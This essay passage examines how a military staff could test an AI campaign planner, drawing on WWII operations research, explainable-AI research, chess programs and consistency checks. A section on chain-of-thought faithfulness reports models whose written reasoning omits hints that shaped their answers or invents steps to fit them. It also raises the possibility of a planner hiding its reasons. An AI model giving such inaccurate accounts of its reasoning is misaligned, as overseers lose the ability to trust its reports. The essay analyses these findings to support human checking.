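A stated forecast is the part of the plan most like a decrypt, because events can confirm or refute it, as the prisoner count at Brest confirmed Ultra's figure. But a correct forecast would be weaker evidence for the plan than the count was for Ultra. A source that is right about one garrison is likely to be right about the next, because both reports come from the enemy's own messages. A planner, however, could correctly predict that the enemy will move missiles onto the abandoned island and still be wrong that this is worth an airfield.

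An officer like the Ultra representative would be worth having alongside an AI planner. This officer would have trained with the planner's developers and would know what data it had used, what it had been told to maximise and what kinds of problem it had failed on. The officer would also read the staff's own estimates, brief the commander every day and be independent enough to contradict both the staff and the planner. He or she could not explain why the planner had chosen its plan, but could point out that it had no recent data on the enemy's submarines, or that nobody had asked it to value the airfield after day 60. The player at the Army War College who deferred to an AI plan because the machine had approved it had no one to point out such gaps.

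A second practice, suggested by the trouble with Hut 3's map references, is to mark every figure in the plan as reported, estimated or assumed. The wartime rule on reconnaissance was meant to deceive the Germans, but it is also worth keeping because it often led someone to check the message before anyone dropped a bomb.

Officers in the field had to burn Ultra signals after use, even though Hut 3 sent Freyberg signals that referred back to earlier ones. The same rule would harm a staff working with an AI planner. The staff should keep every forecast, including the ones that turn out wrong, because it will need them to judge how far to trust the next one.

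## Why did Second World War commanders accept scientific advice that contradicted experience?

Unlike Ultra, operations research had no hidden source. The advice came from scientists who worked nearby and used tables of figures, but it sometimes contradicted what experienced officers believed. In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951), who had both worked in the US Navy's research group, define the subject as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations they control. The scientists studied reports of past operations, worked out what had affected the results, and predicted what would happen if the force changed its methods, then left the decision to the officer in charge.

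The simplest example is a queue of soldiers washing their mess kits. There were two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long as rinsing. A scientist on his first day suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and on most days the queue disappeared.

Experience was a weaker guide than it seemed, because few people had much of it. A crew on anti-submarine patrol could fly for six months or more before seeing a submarine. HistoryNet reports that Philip Morse told colleagues there was "no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew". Only someone who collected every crew's reports could see a pattern. Morse and Kimball also distrusted the memories of veterans, who tended to recall exciting attacks and forget ordinary ones.

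### Depth charges

RAF Coastal Command, which hunted submarines from the air, began the war with bombs that barely damaged them. Körner (2014), in *Aircraft versus submarine*, describes a direct hit on a British submarine, HMS Snapper, that broke only four light bulbs. The command then switched to depth charges, which explode underwater at a preset depth that the crew could not change during an attack.

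Depth charges dropped from aircraft were first set to explode at 100 or 150 feet. Lancaster University explains that planners had calculated how deep a U-boat, a German submarine, could dive between seeing the aircraft and the explosion. The physicist E. J. Williams, working for Coastal Command, saw that this was the wrong thing to calculate, because a U-boat with time to dive deep also had time to move out of sight, so the aircrew did not know where to aim. They could aim well at a U-boat still on the surface, but the charge exploded too far below it.

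Suppose that a charge set to explode at the right depth sinks one in five submarines that the crew can see, but only one in 50 that have disappeared. In 50 attacks of each kind, the right setting for visible submarines would sink ten, and the right setting for the others would sink one. Crews should therefore set the charges for visible submarines, because those attacks are more likely to work.

According to Morse and Kimball, squadrons had compromised on a depth-charge setting of 50 feet and argued for a year about whether to go deeper or shallower. Reports showed that the submarine was on the surface in 40 percent of attacks and partly visible in another 10 percent. Analysts predicted that a 25-foot setting would at least triple the chance of success. Coastal Command adopted that setting and told pilots not to attack a submarine that had been under for more than half a minute. Within a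 few months, attacks were more than twice as effective.

That is less than predicted, and the new setting may not explain all of it. The historian Colin Baxter presents the depth charge filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, as the effective weapon Coastal Command had lacked.

### Larger convoys

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys surrounded by escort warships. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who set up the Admiralty's research department in January 1942, argued that large convoys were safer than small ones, even though they looked like larger targets. Weapons and Warfare lists the findings behind his case. U-boats were about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. Their chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat sank the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because there were always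 more targets than it could attack.

A large convoy needs fewer escorts per ship because its perimeter grows more slowly than the number of ships. If each of *m* ships takes up an area *a*, the convoy covers an area *ma*. A circle of that area has a perimeter of 2√(π*ma*), so doubling the number of ships lengthens the perimeter by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Suppose each ship takes up a quarter of a square mile. Forty ships then cover 10 square miles inside a perimeter of 11.2 miles, which six escorts can guard at one every 1.9 miles. Eighty ships have a perimeter of 15.9 miles and need nine escorts at about the same spacing, whereas two convoys of 40 would need 12 in total.

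Suppose that a convoy has an even chance of being attacked on each crossing and that an attack sinks four ships. Two convoys of 40 lose four ships between them on average. One convoy of 80 with nine escorts loses two, because the U-boats have one convoy to attack instead of two. Sending all 12 escorts with it reduces the loss further, to about 1.4 ships if losses fall in proportion to the spacing between escorts.

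Morse and Kimball reached a similar result from records of attacks in 1941 and 1942. The number of merchant ships sunk per attack did not depend on the size of the convoy. It rose in proportion to the number of U-boats and fell roughly in proportion to the number of escorts. The number of U-boats sunk rose in proportion to both. Doubling the escorts therefore halved the number of merchant ships sunk and doubled the number of U-boats sunk, so the Germans lost four times as many U-boats for each merchant ship they sank. Morse and Kimball warn that the relation fails when there are very few or very many escorts.

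The figure that mattered was the percentage of all ships crossing the ocean that were lost. An officer reading the same records might have decided that convoy size made no difference, because large and small convoys lost equal numbers of ships per attack. The naval authorities made larger convoys standard after a trial bore out the prediction. The gain was greater than predicted, because attacking the convoys became so dangerous that the U-boats went elsewhere. New radar and more air cover also helped to drive them away, so it is hard to tell how much convoy size contributed.

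### Patrols, guns and suicide planes

In one region, American planners sent most anti-submarine flights close to shore, where crews reported most of their sightings. Morse and Kimball describe how analysts divided the sightings in each zone by the hours flown there. Crews spent three-quarters of their flying hours in the inner zone and less than 1 percent in the outermost, but an hour in the outermost zone produced ten times as many sightings. Crews had seen more submarines near the shore only because they spent so much time there.

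The analysts calculated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month from the inshore zone to the outer zone would roughly double the sightings if the submarines did not change their behaviour. When the planners moved some of the flights, submarines in the outer zone grew more wary, and sightings there dropped to four or five per thousand hours. That was still three times the inshore rate, so the advice was right even though its benefit had shrunk.

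In another case, the British argued for nearly a year about whether anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships were worth their cost, since the gunners shot down only about 4 percent of attacking planes. But the guns were there to protect the ships, so analysts compared ships that fired with ships that did not. They found that firing spoiled the pilots' aim enough to cut the chance of being sunk by more than half, which settled the argument in favour of the guns.

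A later study of 477 Japanese suicide attacks produced less certain evidence. The analysts advised large warships to turn sharply and small ones to turn slowly, because violent turns upset the small ships' gunners. They also advised all ships to turn their sides towards steeply diving planes and away from low ones, although many officers believed the opposite about low planes. Planes hit 29 percent of the ships that had manoeuvred this way and 47 percent of the others. But the analysts had derived the rules from these same attacks, so some of the difference may have been chance. The improvement after the new depth setting is better evidence because it came after the prediction.

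### What Abraham Wald wrote

In the best-known story about wartime statistics, officers want to put armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to put it on the engines, which have few holes because bombers hit there did not return.

Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, is a reprint of the eight memoranda that he actually wrote in 1943. Most of them estimate the chance that an aircraft survives a given number of hits. In one example, 400 aircraft go out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. Let *q* be the chance of surviving a single hit, and assume that earlier hits make no difference. Since only a fraction *q*² of the aircraft hit twice come back, dividing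 the 5 percent that returned with two hits by *q*² gives the share hit twice in the first place. The shares for all numbers of hits must add up to the 20 percent that did not come home untouched:

0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20

The solution is *q* = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing an aircraft down. Wald inferred this from the aircraft that returned, assuming that enemy fire had caused every loss.

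The last memorandum is the closest to the story. In its invented data, the engines made up about 25 percent of the target seen from the front but took only 14 percent of the cannon hits on returning aircraft. Wald calculated that a cannon hit to the engine would bring down an aircraft 53 percent of the time, and noted that such results could guide where to place armour.

*The Legend of Abraham Wald* (Casselman) found very little evidence for the confrontation with the officers. Its postscript includes a later statement by W. Allen Wallis, who had run the group, that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. So the mistake was probably real, and Wald's methods did correct it on paper, but neither the memoranda nor Wallis's statement shows a commander changing his mind. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) found that even the familiar picture of an aeroplane covered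 in red dots was drawn only around 2005, by a web designer.

By June 1944 the US Navy could not explain the loss of about 15 submarines. Morse and Kimball recount that American crews had hit about two Japanese submarines for every three they missed, and that 27 American submarines had reported being attacked and missed by Japanese ones. If the Japanese submarines were equally accurate, they would also have sunk about 18. The Navy acted on this estimate by adding torpedo detectors and changing its tactics. The estimate later proved far too high, since mines and accidents had caused many of the losses, but the error did little harm because the precautions were easy to adopt. Reports suggested that they saved three or four submarines.

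### The gun turrets

In *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), Freeman Dyson recalls joining the research section of RAF Bomber Command in July 1943, aged 19. Official doctrine held that crews became safer with experience, but he compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found that they were lost at the same rate. He wrote in the second part of the essay, in MIT Technology Review, that the Command never accepted this. Among RAF fighter pilots, by contrast, Morse and Kimball report that the chance of being shot down fell by two-thirds between the first combat and the sixth.

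Dyson and his colleague Reuben Smeed inferred that the gunners were of little use at night. They wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, which would have cut the Lancaster's crew from seven to five, but Bomber Command kept the turrets. 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* quotes Dyson as writing that an extra 50 miles an hour might have made an enormous difference.

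Nobody can say how many crews the change would have saved. The scientists had also missed the reason for the pattern in their figures. German fighters carried guns that fired upwards, and attacked from below, where the crew could not see them. Dyson learned of this only after the war and called the oversight the section's own failure. If the scientists had known, they might have recommended a better view downwards as well as fewer turrets. The figures alone showed that something was wrong with the doctrine, but the scientists needed to know the cause to choose the best remedy.

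### The dispute over bombing

Scientists could compare ways of using aircraft when every option served the same purpose. For the second half of 1942, Morse and Kimball estimate that 100 flights saved about 30 ships if they protected threatened convoys, three if they escorted every convoy, four or five if they hunted U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, and one if they bombed U-boat bases. The scientists had no equally good measure for comparing attacks on ships with attacks on cities.

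Scientists disagreed about the effect of bombing cities. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's personal scientific adviser, had his own statistical section, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). In March 1942 he told Churchill that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. The bombing went ahead even though Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, thought Cherwell's estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high and Blackett thought it was six times too high.

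Cherwell had multiplied the number of bombers by the flights each would survive, the bombs carried per flight, the share that would hit built-up areas and the houses destroyed per ton. If each of five such figures is 40 percent too high, the product is more than five times the correct figure. No quick trial could test his estimate, because it covered the total effect of more than a year of bombing. Blackett and Tizard made their objections outside Bomber Command. Dyson recalled in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design* that nobody inside it ever said the basic strategy was wrong.

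### What persuaded the commanders

An officer could follow the arguments for the depth setting, the convoys and the patrols in a few minutes. Morse and Kimball observe that where studies had striking effects, the analysis was usually "cogent but not complicated". The changes were also easy to make, and to reverse if they failed, because they needed only a different fuse setting, sailing schedule or patrol map. Crews repeated the same operations constantly, so results came within weeks or months.

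The scientists also had to reach people who could act on their advice. In 1918 a naval reservist named Appleyard printed a mathematical analysis of convoy defence. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* says it was ignored and stayed in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War. Blackett, by contrast, worked directly for the people who controlled the aircraft and convoys, and he could choose his own questions. A review published by the Naval Submarine League quotes his observation that research groups usually found the vital problems themselves rather than getting them from the staff.

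Most of this evidence comes from the scientists, who naturally remembered their successes. Commanders were less consistent. Air Marshal John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in 1943, disparaged slide-rule strategy in his autobiography, but according to Weapons and Warfare, in 1946 he had given Blackett, Williams and their colleagues much of the credit for defeating the U-boat. A simple argument and a feasible trial were not always enough to persuade commanders. Bomber Command could have flown a few Lancasters without turrets for a month, but it had already rejected the finding behind the idea, and if the finding was wrong, those crews would have lacked guns they needed.

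### Trying part of the strait plan

The strait plan has no argument that an officer could follow in minutes or even weeks. Giving up the airfield is a serious loss and may be impossible to reverse, since the force might have to fight to get it back. The main result comes on day 60, and even the earlier sign, the enemy moving missiles onto the island by day 20, would come eight days after the withdrawal.

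Small trials could restore some of the speed and reversibility. Before day 12, the force could fly all its air cover from other bases for three days while keeping the airfield ready, and see whether the ships were still protected. It could also leave a minor outpost and watch whether the enemy moved missiles there. Either trial would produce a result within days, and the force could recover from a bad one. Neither would reveal the planner's reasons, but if the enemy did something the planner had predicted and the staff had thought absurd, the staff would have grounds to take its other forecasts more seriously.

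Trials also have a drawback that the mess-kit queue did not, because the enemy can observe them and adapt. The submarines became more wary once aircraft appeared in the outer zone, and an enemy who had lost missiles at one abandoned outpost might leave the island alone. Morse and Kimball add that staff cannot use small variations on existing tactics to predict the effect of a completely different combination. If the withdrawal works only together with ten other moves, a small version could fail even though the whole plan is sound. The staff should therefore have the planner forecast each trial's result at the scale the force will run it. Otherwise, if a trial failed, they would not know whether the plan was wrong or the trial was too small.

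## Can an AI planner be made to explain its plan?

The staff might learn from small trials that parts of the strait plan work, but not why they work. The most direct way to find out is to ask the planner to explain. Software can already produce several kinds of explanation, and a staff could rely on some much more than others.

### DARPA's program

The US military paid for research on this problem before it had AI planners. In May 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a four-year program called Explainable AI. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the armed forces wanted to work alongside learning machines, but that operators could not manage such machines well without understanding them. Older AI systems followed logical rules and could print every inference step, although users needed more than a printout to understand them. Neural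 networks had no such steps to print, and the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain.

DARPA set two kinds of problem. In data analytics, software searches large amounts of imagery and video and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who must weed out the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends drones or other machines on missions and must then decide which tasks to give them next. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Their test problems, such as driving a simulated car or playing StarCraft II, were much smaller than a military campaign. But in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) wanted users to be able to ask questions such as "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?", and these would suit the strait plan well.

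The planned experiments would compare people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none. The teams would ask users whether they liked the explanations, and measure whether users could predict what the system would do and whether their own decisions improved.

By 2021 the user studies had involved about 12,700 participants. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a briefing by Turek, the program's leader, reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations. But their work improved only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting it could make them do worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the program, concluded that an explanation has to be closely tailored to its situation, so a method that works for drone video may be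 of little use to a campaign staff.

Another of Turek's examples limits how much encouragement a commander can take from the result about wrong answers. Radiologists looked at chest scans alongside examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at recognising the condition. Officers might likewise learn to predict what an AI planner will recommend without being able to tell whether it is right.

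### Why not keep the airfield?

Explainable planning, a separate field, deals with software that builds plans from an explicit model. The model lists the starting situation, the available actions, what each action requires and changes, and what resources it uses. The software then searches for the best sequence of actions.

People who ask why a plan includes some step usually have an alternative in mind. For example, a commander's staff might ask why the force should give up an airfield instead of holding it. Contrastive explanation, which researchers at King's College London helped to develop, answers such questions by comparing the original plan with one that includes the alternative. To produce the second plan, the software requires the force to hold the airfield and plans the whole campaign again, leaving everything else free to change.

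Suppose the planner estimates that the staff's plan has a 58 percent chance of success and that the best plan for holding the airfield has a 64 percent chance. The 20-point gap between the strait plan's 70 percent and the staff's own estimate of 50 percent for its plan then has three parts. Eight points are a disagreement about how well the staff's plan would do. Six come from improvements the force could make while keeping the airfield. Only the last six depend on the withdrawal, and a commander who needs the airfield after day 60 might well decide to forgo them.

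The staff could then ask narrower questions, such as how much worse the plan becomes if the withdrawal happens on day 20 instead of day 12. If it becomes almost no worse, the commander gains eight days for trials. Comparing the plans in detail may also suggest a reason for the withdrawal. For example, the plan that holds the airfield might use four escorts to protect supply ships and therefore start clearing mines nine days later.

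The comparison is fair only if the planner searches as hard for the alternative as it did for its original plan. Otherwise holding the airfield will look worse than it is. Both estimates also come from the same model. An error about the weather might affect both plans equally and leave the gap unchanged, but an error about the island's defences would distort the comparison the commander cares about.

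### When the staff and the planner disagree about the facts

A good plan can look absurd to someone whose beliefs about the situation differ from the planner's. Model reconciliation, a method from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, compares the planner's model with the human's. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to the human's model that would make the plan the best one available.

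If the models differ on 200 points, the software can try each correction alone, then all 19,900 pairs, and so on, though practical programs use shortcuts. For the strait plan, it might find that two corrections are enough. In the planner's model, the enemy has 12 mobile missile launchers, not the 30 the staff assumed, and will move launchers onto any island the force abandons. Giving up the airfield makes sense only if both are true, because it then draws scarce launchers away from the strait.

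The staff could then investigate. Intelligence officers can count launchers in photographs, and the trial withdrawal from a minor outpost might show whether the enemy moves in. The planner, rather than the staff, might have the wrong facts. If last week's photographs show 30 launchers, the staff should correct the planner's model and have it plan again.

A very short explanation can mislead, because it includes only enough facts to make the plan look best. The models might also differ on whether the launchers could return to the strait in a single night, and a commander who learned of this difference could again think the withdrawal foolish. Kambhampati's group distinguishes the shortest explanation from a longer one that stays valid no matter how many other differences come to light. The longer one is safer for a decision that the force cannot easily reverse.

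Reconciliation also requires someone to write down what the staff believes, and officers may never have put much of that into words. The method suits planners with explicit rules better than systems that learn to produce recommendations directly from data. Park and colleagues note that critics often fault such systems for being hard to interpret.

A deeper problem is that people can have all the same facts as the planner and still find its plan baffling. Lee Sedol and AlphaGo had the same board and rules, so correcting Lee's facts would not have made move 37 look good to him. AlphaGo was better at judging where the possible continuations led. If the strait plan is surprising for the same reason, there will be nothing for reconciliation to correct.

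### Do written reasons reflect what drove the answer?

A language model would answer the question about the airfield within seconds, in good staff prose. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer. Hill and Blair compare explanations that an AI system produces afterwards to the story of Santa Claus, which gives a child a satisfying but false account of how the presents got there. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer.

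In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that the answer is C, and models often chose the hinted answer when they would otherwise have chosen another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. In the rest, the written reasoning omitted the hint even though it had helped determine the answer.

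Barez and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers examined a model's internal activity. In one, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the 4 and invented an intermediate value to fit. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for sums of about that size, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one.

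Written reasoning still has some value despite these results. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. They also cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same training in reasoning. R1's rates of 39 and 59 percent on different tests suggest that the result depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

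Even when the written steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small open models solve mathematics problems, restarted the reasoning 50 times from each step, and counted how often it led to the same final answer. In one solution, the model looked for a mistake in two steps that began with almost the same words. One step made no difference, while the other, in which the model found a wrong sign, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 percent to 94 percent. Other language models, given only the text, picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did but fell well short of what was possible.

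Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reasoned at length, did better mainly because they were already likely to be right before they wrote the first step. But on harder problems, nearly every solution contained at least one step that mattered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A 60-day campaign is a hard problem, so a planner's written reasoning might contribute to its plan. The staff would still be reading hundreds of plausible lines without knowing which ones the withdrawal depended on.

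### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation is useful if it helps a commander accept good advice and reject bad advice. In many experiments, explanations have done only the first. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, 40 percent of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7 percent did with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a task of matching papers to reviewers in which the explanations were highlighted text. Most people found the highlights helpful, but they made worse decisions with them.

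Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

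Those numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Relying on the sources was also generally sensible. The AI was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8 percent of the others. But people learn to trust a sign that is usually reliable, which makes it more harmful when it is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, but explanations and sources also made them less willing to ask further questions. The same reluctance would be a serious problem for a staff testing a plan.

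The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from logic questions in the American law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5 percent of the time when it was right, and recovered from its mistakes 27.5 percent of the time. With a written explanation from a language model, the figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent. The explanations probably helped because a law-school test question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step against the text. An officer who reads that losing an airfield will throw the enemy off balance has nothing to check that claim against.

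### What the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Even if an AI planner cannot put its reasons into words, people may be able to learn those reasons from examples. The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program's neural network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

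When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity at each position as a list of numbers, *z*. They then looked for a second list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that multiplying *v* and *z* entry by entry and adding up the results gave a higher total along the preferred continuation than along inferior ones. Such a *v* represents a concept, something that the better line of play has more of. (For ideas about avoiding a danger, they looked for a lower total.)

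Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6 percent of the concepts because an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn them from examples. They then discarded 27.1 percent of the rest because those concepts also fitted games between humans.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts. The grandmaster then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any written explanation, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

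| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle resembles the strait plan. White is attacking Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

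In another puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, lets a pawn drive it away, and retreats to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces. White then stands better, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square. Anyone with a chess program can check this explanation by moving the pawn back.

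Four players are a very small sample, and no grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think world champions do that anyway. They also selected the concepts for being teachable. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human ideas such as control of the centre were up to 85 percent recoverable from the early layers of another strong chess network, but only 50 to 65 percent from the deeper layers that make it play so well. Some of the concepts such a program uses may have no human equivalent that a teacher could find.

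A military staff could try the same method in simulation. The planner would produce several dozen campaigns, some in which giving up a base helps and some in which it does not, and officers would learn to tell them apart. Their score on new cases would measure how much they had understood. But unlike a chess program, which can train on the real game, the planner trains on somebody's model of a war, so officers who learned its methods perfectly would also learn any mistakes in the model.

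### What armed forces require

Official policy requires less explanation than a military staff would want. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require military AI to be traceable, meaning that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 principles call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Britain's 2022 policy goes further by requiring relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system's outputs as well as the system itself.

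The word "appropriate" leaves most of the question open. An American headquarters with complete records of how developers built and tested its planner could make a good case for traceability, even if no one knew why the force should leave the island. A commander would find that harder to defend under the British wording, but could still argue that it is enough to understand the planner's record and limits.

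In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals its users intend. A headquarters that wants an AI planner to contrast plans or list disputed facts would be wise to specify those features when it buys the software.

### Changing the stated reason

Suppose a language model that had helped write the strait plan gave two explanations for the withdrawal. The first is that leaving the island will unbalance the enemy and regain the initiative. The second is that the enemy has only 12 launchers and will move at least four of them to the island by day 20. Many officers would find the first more persuasive because it sounds like doctrine, but the staff could test only the second, by looking for the launchers in photographs.

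The staff should also test whether the plan really depends on the launchers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, suggests changing the factor a model cited as decisive and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The staff would tell the planner that the enemy has 30 launchers and have it plan again, preferably in a fresh session with no record of its earlier explanation. If it still gives up the airfield, the number of launchers was not the deciding reason. If it now holds the airfield, the explanation has passed the test, at least for a planner that is not deliberately hiding its reasons.

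Passing the test shows that the planner's choice depends on the number of launchers, but somebody still has to confirm that there are 12. A planner can faithfully report reasoning that rests on a wrong count, and the facts it cites can be correct even if they weren't its reasons for the choice, so the staff needs to check both how the planner made its choice and what it claims about the enemy.

This works when a plan depends on a few facts. If withdrawal is the better choice only because of hundreds of small effects, changing any one of them won't change the plan, so every short explanation will fail the test. The staff could then tell the commander that holding the airfield is about six points worse than withdrawing by the planner's estimate, but they couldn't explain why.

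## Can errors be found in a plan that nobody understands?

Mathematicians can now verify a result before anyone understands it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. It had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on whether a step looks plausible or whether a reader can see its purpose.

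A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but only a person can judge whether it is the theorem that people wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

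### What software can check

Software can check some parts of a campaign plan in much the same way, because checking fuel, timings, ranges and standing rules is a matter of arithmetic and logic. Suppose, after the withdrawal on day 12, the strait plan has 24 fighters a day flying from a mainland base 450 miles from the strait. If they can fly only 350 miles out and return without refuelling, all 24 need a tanker aircraft. If one tanker flight can refuel six fighters, the plan needs four tanker flights a day, and software would reject a schedule with three. The software could also confirm that no ship has to be in two places at once and that no merchant ship enters a channel before the minesweepers have finished.

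This would already catch many errors. The players at the Army War College took half an hour to notice that their AI plan ignored limited resources, and a program that added up the resources would have caught the error at once. A simple rule would also have rejected the infrared weapon that a DASH-2 tool proposed for cloudy weather, if somebody had thought to write it.

Tests of fuel and timing cannot distinguish a useful withdrawal from a pointless one. They also cannot settle how the enemy will react, or whether a neutral government will close its ports when it sees the island fall. A program could confirm that if the enemy moves four of its 12 launchers to the island, the other eight cannot cover the whole strait, but it could not confirm that the enemy will move them. Programmers can write assumptions about the enemy into a simulation and check the plan against that, but then the guarantee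 covers only the simulation.

### Contradictions

Even when nobody knows the right answer, a model's answers can contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models by looking for such contradictions. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give the team at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40 percent for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which.

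Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human, by checking whether its scores were consistent. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should not change. In 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. The score should also stay about the same after Leela's own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

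An amateur who plays far below Leela's level could recognise these contradictions. Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random testing missed many of the worst ones. A program that evolved test positions to make the contradictions as large as possible found up to nine times as many severe failures as random testing did.

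Fluri and colleagues then asked two language models about future events and scored each contradiction from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score was above 0.2.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a record or running total move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
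| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, and current ones would presumably do better on the simple checks. But GPT-4 improved least on the most complicated check, which suggests that harder checks may still find errors in better models.

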